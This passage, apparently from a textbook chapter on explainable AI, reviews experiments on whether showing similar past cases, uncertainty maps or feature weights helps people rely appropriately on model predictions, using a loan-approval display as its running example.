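| Errors on similar loans | None, but the lender used the same loan to choose the rule. |
| Warning | Too few similar loans to check this prediction. Review before deciding. |

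The two weights are SHAP contributions, calculated with all nine loans as reference cases. B's two late payments lower the risk because most past defaulters had four or five. The next three rows show that hardly any past loans support the reason the weights give for refusing the loan. Without those rows, that reason would look complete to the officer.

The draft leaves out the trust score because a value of 1.8 would look reassuring but wouldn't help the officer check anything. It also leaves out the share of similar loans that defaulted, because a figure of 100% means little when it is based on only one loan.

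B could receive a shorter version, with the prediction, the reasons and the words "fewer than five similar past loans", but without the past borrower's details.

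## Do people decide better when they see it?

In the draft display for applicant B, the loan officer sees a warning that only one similar past loan exists. Researchers test whether such information improves decisions by giving people predictions with and without it and comparing how often they decide correctly.

Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means overriding right advice. If B would have repaid, an officer who accepts the prediction "default" is over-relying on the model. Good experiments also record what people decide on their own, because someone who agrees with the model might have reached the same answer without it.

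### Why a rise in trust proves little

A display that makes people trust every prediction more will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. A questionnaire about trust cannot show which effect is larger.

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) relied on such ratings in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*. They asked 196 online participants, from novices to computer science students, to imagine buying a model that reads handwritten digits. Of these, 96 saw only accuracy figures. The other 100 also saw a map of the whole data set that marked the cases where the model was uncertain, with pictures of a few of them.

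The map group compared two models with equal accuracy figures. They put more trust in the one with fewer uncertain cases, rating it 2.9 on average against 3.5 for the other, on a scale where 1 is best. That model was designed to be the better one, so Newen and colleagues conclude that the map helps people trust the right model. However, 36 of the 85 people who explained their choice judged only by the number of uncertain points, so they would also have trusted a bad model that rarely reports uncertainty. Another 29 checked whether the pictures labelled "uncertain" looked hard to read, which is a better test.

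The map made no significant difference to satisfaction or trust compared with the accuracy figures alone. Participants mistrusted it slightly more, a result that Newen and colleagues call significant although its p-value of 0.070 is above their own 5% threshold. Participants found the coloured background the most confusing part. It was white where there were too few data for an estimate, which makes it the part most like a display of training-data coverage. Participants didn't have to accept or reject individual predictions, so the study can't show whether the map improves decisions.

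### Following too often, or at the wrong times

Even counting right and wrong decisions can lead to contradictory conclusions. In many experiments, people with a model's advice do worse than the model alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. But most of their mistakes come from following wrong advice, which suggests the opposite. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, trace this contradiction to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges each decision by an outcome that nobody knew at the time.

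They start from the cases where the person and the model disagree, and define the reliance level as the share of these in which the person adopts the model's answer:

$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final answer} = \text{model's answer} \mid \text{the two answers differ}) .$$

They then imagine an ideal decision maker who knows, from everything on the screen, how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the more likely one. The appropriate level of reliance is how much this person relies on the model. Relying on it more than that is over-reliance, and relying on it less is under-reliance.

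Suppose a loan officer and a model disagree on 100 applications. The model is right on 60 of them and the officer on 40. The model is right on 45 of the 50 applications with many similar past loans, and on 15 of the 50 with few. Nothing else on the screen helps to tell who is right.

| Decision maker | Follows the model on | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 100 | 60 |
| Ideal | the 50 with many similar loans | 80 |
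| Ideal, but must follow the model 70 times | those 50 and 20 others | 72 |
| Actual officer | 40 with many similar loans and 30 with few | 60 |

The officer could have gained 20 right decisions over always following the model, but gained none. Guo and colleagues divide this shortfall into two parts:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^{m}}{R - R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^{m} - B}{R - R_0} .$$

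Here $R$ is the ideal result (80), $R_0$ is the result of the best fixed rule (60), $R^m$ is the best possible result at the officer's own reliance level (72), and $B$ is the officer's actual result (60). The reliance loss is 8/20, or 40%, because the officer followed the model 70 times instead of 50. The discrimination loss is 12/20, or 60%, because the officer followed it on the wrong applications.

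Telling the officer to trust the model less could lead to worse decisions. If the officer followed the model on 50 applications chosen at random, only about 50 decisions would be right. The officer needs a way to tell the two kinds of application apart, and a reliability signal is supposed to provide one.

Guo and colleagues applied this to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with a model's help. They followed the model more often than the ideal decision maker would, but the reliance loss was very small. Nearly all of the shortfall came from following the model on the wrong questions. Bansal and colleagues had instead suggested that explanations did not help because people over-relied on the model.

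In another, by Lai and Tan, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The model was so much better at this that even an ideal decision maker would have gained little from people's judgement, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and model doing better together. Telling people the model's accuracy still helped more than showing them a heat map of important words, mainly because they chose better when to follow the model. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who received advice estimated the probabilities better than those who worked alone, but their yes-or-no decisions were hardly any better.

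The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain in such studies. When every case is unique, the main calculation lets the ideal decision maker learn from the recorded outcome of that same case, which overstates the ideal result. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions. They suggest that explanations should show when the model's advice tends to be right, instead of only describing how the model decides, as LIME and SHAP do.

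### Similar images

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared showing people similar training images with showing them attribution maps, local explanations that highlight the pixels that mattered. The 320 lay participants judged whether a network had labelled each photograph correctly. About half judged everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the rest judged dog breeds. Everyone saw the network's confidence. Some groups also saw a heat map, and another also saw the three training images of the predicted class whose embeddings were closest to the new photograph's.

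| Shown with the confidence | Correct, ImageNet | Correct, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heat map (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map (extremal perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the nearest images did best, significantly better than GradCAM and the map of the main object. In one example, the network misclassified a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The nearest lorikeet images showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so people could see the mistake. A heat map would often just highlight the bird, whether or not the label was right.

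With dogs, people decided significantly worse with the nearest images than with the network's confidence alone. When the network mistook a dog for a similar breed, the nearest images showed dogs that lay participants could hardly tell from the one in the photograph, so the images seemed to support the wrong label.

The test was unusually hard because only a third of the photographs had correct labels. Another third had ordinary mistakes, and the rest were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any of the dog groups. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated the results for unaltered photographs with the usual share of errors. On these, people shown the nearest dogs were right 82.9% of the time, slightly more often than an automatic rule that accepted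 every label with a confidence of at least 50% (81.1%). People shown the confidence alone or a heat map did worse than the rule. Showing neighbours therefore did harm mainly on the altered photographs.

The experiment probably understates how much training examples can help. Every participant, even in the groups without neighbours, saw three random training images of the predicted class before each question, so the table measures only the added benefit of showing the *nearest* images. All three neighbours also came from the predicted class, so unlike the trust score, they could not show that another class was closer.

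Nguyen and colleagues repeated part of the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The six who saw neighbours were right on 77% of the photographs, and the five who saw GradCAM were right on 68%. The difference is in the same direction as in the lay results, but the groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

### Neighbours that change people's own judgement

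A person can also use neighbours to work out what a classifier will do. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested this with 149 online participants, two thirds of whom had no experience with image classifiers. For each of 60 photographs, participants said whether it was about baseball and whether the classifier would say it was, then saw the classifier's answer. After the first 20 photographs, one group continued with single photographs, while the other also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours.

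In the last block of 20 photographs, people shown neighbours correctly predicted the classifier's answer for 14.3 on average, and the others for 12.8. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the classifier was right on 14 of the 20, so someone who always expected it to be right would have scored 14, slightly less than the people shown neighbours and more than the others.

The neighbours also made people worse at recognising baseball. People who saw single photographs recognised it correctly about 98% of the time throughout. In the group with neighbours, accuracy fell from 98.9% before the neighbours appeared to 92.4% and 93.4% in the two blocks with them. A photograph of another sport may look more like baseball when it appears above four baseball photographs. This matters because people should be using their own judgement to catch the model's errors.

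Glasgow and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by choosing photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class. They also found the neighbours after flattening the embeddings to two dimensions, so some may not have been very similar to the photograph. The harm might be smaller with better neighbours.

### Labelled leaves

Similar cases helped much more in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020). The participants were 33 staff members of an American national laboratory, 16 of whom worked with data analysis or machine learning. They decided whether to follow a classifier that named the species of a leaf. The classifier was right on 20 of the 27 leaves in each condition, and participants learned after every decision whether it had been right.

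The display showed training leaves similar to the new one, along with the nearest leaves of other species. In half the conditions the leaves appeared as photographs, and in the other half as circular charts of the 14 features the classifier used. Participants also worked without any examples.

Yang and colleagues report effects as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread. A $d$ of 0.8 counts as large by convention. In the main comparison, showing examples increased appropriate reliance by 0.84 and reduced over-reliance by 1.01 relative to showing none. Photographs also reduced under-reliance, but the evidence was unclear for charts. Appropriate reliance was much higher with photographs than with charts ($d$ = 1.90), and people who saw photographs made good decisions almost every time.

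These results may have little to do with understanding the classifier. The charts showed exactly what it used, while the photographs contained details it never received. Most people cannot name a leaf but can match it to labelled pictures, so the photographs helped participants identify the leaves themselves. That help is valuable, but for a loan there may be no such picture, only the few numbers the model already has.

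Yang and colleagues also explain why they did not measure trust alone. Some of their displays increased trust where it was unwarranted, and a study that counted any increase as a success would have missed this.

### Similar cases and the model's errors on them

None of these displays showed whether the model had been right on the similar cases. The study in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) did, so it is the closest test of the local fit principle. Of its 26 participants, 19 had often used machine learning or considered themselves experts in it. Half of the 26 judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

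Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then later judged the same cases in a different order with a model's prediction. For eight cases they also saw LIME's feature weights, and for the other eight they also saw the two nearest training cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The model was right on ten of the 16 cases, which was below its usual accuracy because the researchers deliberately included more of its errors.

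The published counts for the two tasks can be combined into one table of correct decisions:

| | Alone | With feature weights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| Model wrong | 44% | 21% | 44% |

Both displays helped equally when the model was right. When it was wrong, people shown feature weights made only about half as many correct decisions as they had alone, while those shown similar cases did as well as before. Overall, people shown similar cases were right about 71% of the time on each task, compared with 62.5% for the model and 60% to 61% for the same people on their own.

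The model's errors on the neighbours seem to explain much of this. The next table covers the 78 decisions in which the model was wrong and participants saw similar cases:

| Model's errors on the two similar cases | Decisions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 |
| None wrong | 33 | 9 |

When the model had been wrong on both neighbours, participants nearly always overrode its prediction. Two wrong neighbours were strong evidence of an error here, since they never occurred in the 130 decisions where the model was right. When the model's prediction was wrong but it had been right on both neighbours, most participants accepted the prediction. The neighbours came from the training data, so being right on both is only weak evidence that the model is right on a new case.

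Participants thought aloud, which gives some idea of how they used the display. When shown feature weights, several gave up their own opinion because the weights seemed reasonable or because they could not judge them. When shown similar cases, participants compared the people. One rejected the prediction "teacher" because the biography mentioned the same kind of sophisticated art venues as two similar biographies, both of professors.

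The study is small, and Chen and colleagues ask readers to treat its statistics as exploratory. It also lacked a condition that showed people the prediction without an explanation. Some of the harm in the feature-weight column may therefore come just from seeing a wrong prediction, and the similar cases may have offset more of that harm than the table can show.

### Decisions about unfamiliar cases

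A warning about coverage matters most when the new case is unlike the training data, but people do not seem to become more careful with such cases by themselves. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) ran a randomised experiment on covariate shift, a change in the kinds of case that a model receives. Participants relied on the model *more* for cases from outside its training distribution than for familiar ones. One possible reason is that unfamiliar cases are hard for people too, so they turn to the model for help when it is least useful.

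Telling participants that a model can perform differently on different data reduced this over-reliance, but letting them explore plots of the data and of the model's performance did not seem to help. This is a problem for displays that mark a new case on the distribution of each feature and leave the user to draw the conclusion. The doctors in the electrocardiogram study failed to draw that conclusion with unusual heartbeats.

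People who are allowed to adjust a numerical prediction should change it little for a typical case and be ready to change it a lot for an outlier. *Warnings and Endorsements*, a paper in *Manufacturing and Service Operations Management*, reports an online experiment in which participants' adjustments were too similar for the two kinds of case. The paper proposes labelling outliers with a warning and typical cases with an endorsement.

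Suppose a model's forecasts of late payment are usually off by one day for typical borrowers and by 15 days for outliers. Someone who changes every forecast by about five days makes the typical ones worse and still leaves the outliers off by about 10 days at best. A general reminder to be careful would not help much, since it applies equally to both groups. If each case is labelled as typical or an outlier, the user can see which forecasts need attention, though not in which direction to change them.

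### Richer advice and the same blind spots

Adding detail to advice can make people follow it more without helping them spot errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a study of 240 people from Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars but were not professionals. Each person judged whether 16 cars were reasonably priced, with advice from a language model that was right on 75% of them. One group saw only the overall advice. Others also saw a written explanation, separate assessments based on the photographs and on the technical data, or both.

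| Shown with the overall advice | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Accuracy and over-reliance both rise down the table. Participants with the richest display followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and they made more correct decisions mainly because it was usually right. Always following the advice would have given 75% accuracy, higher than any group achieved.

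Moving from the plainest display to the richest raised the rate at which people followed correct advice by 9.6 percentage points and lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice by 8.4. If the advice had been right on fewer than about 47% of the cars, the same change in behaviour would have reduced the number of correct decisions. A display that improves decisions on average could therefore make them worse on unfamiliar cases where the model is usually wrong.

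Most of the effect came from cases where the two separate assessments agreed. In those cases, showing the assessments made people follow right advice more often (80%, up from 71%) but override wrong advice less often (25%, down from 37.5%). When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right on 75% of them whether or not the assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but participants treated it as confirmation.

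The experiment did not test similar past cases, and in real use agreement is often informative. But the result suggests that people may also read too much into a list of neighbours that all had the same outcome. Users need to know how often predictions with that much agreement have been wrong. Participants had no such figure and no feedback from which to work it out.

### Experts in what?

Most of this evidence comes from lay participants, including the two largest experiments described here in detail, one on photographs and one on used cars. The participants called experts were experts in machine learning or data analysis, so the researchers who judged ImageNet photographs or classified leaves were not zoologists or botanists. Yang and colleagues found no clear difference in appropriate reliance between experts and non-experts among the laboratory staff, although the non-experts were more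 confident.

Knowledge of the subject may matter more, because people need it to recognise a wrong prediction. In the used-car experiment, participants who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice. With the dog photographs, by contrast, people could not see the difference between the neighbours and the new case, though a breeder might have seen it at once.

The main evidence from professionals who make such decisions is the small electrocardiogram study, whose results favoured neighbours over LIME highlights. A bank would have to test B's display on its own loan officers to find out whether it helps them, using past applications with known outcomes, including enough unusual ones.
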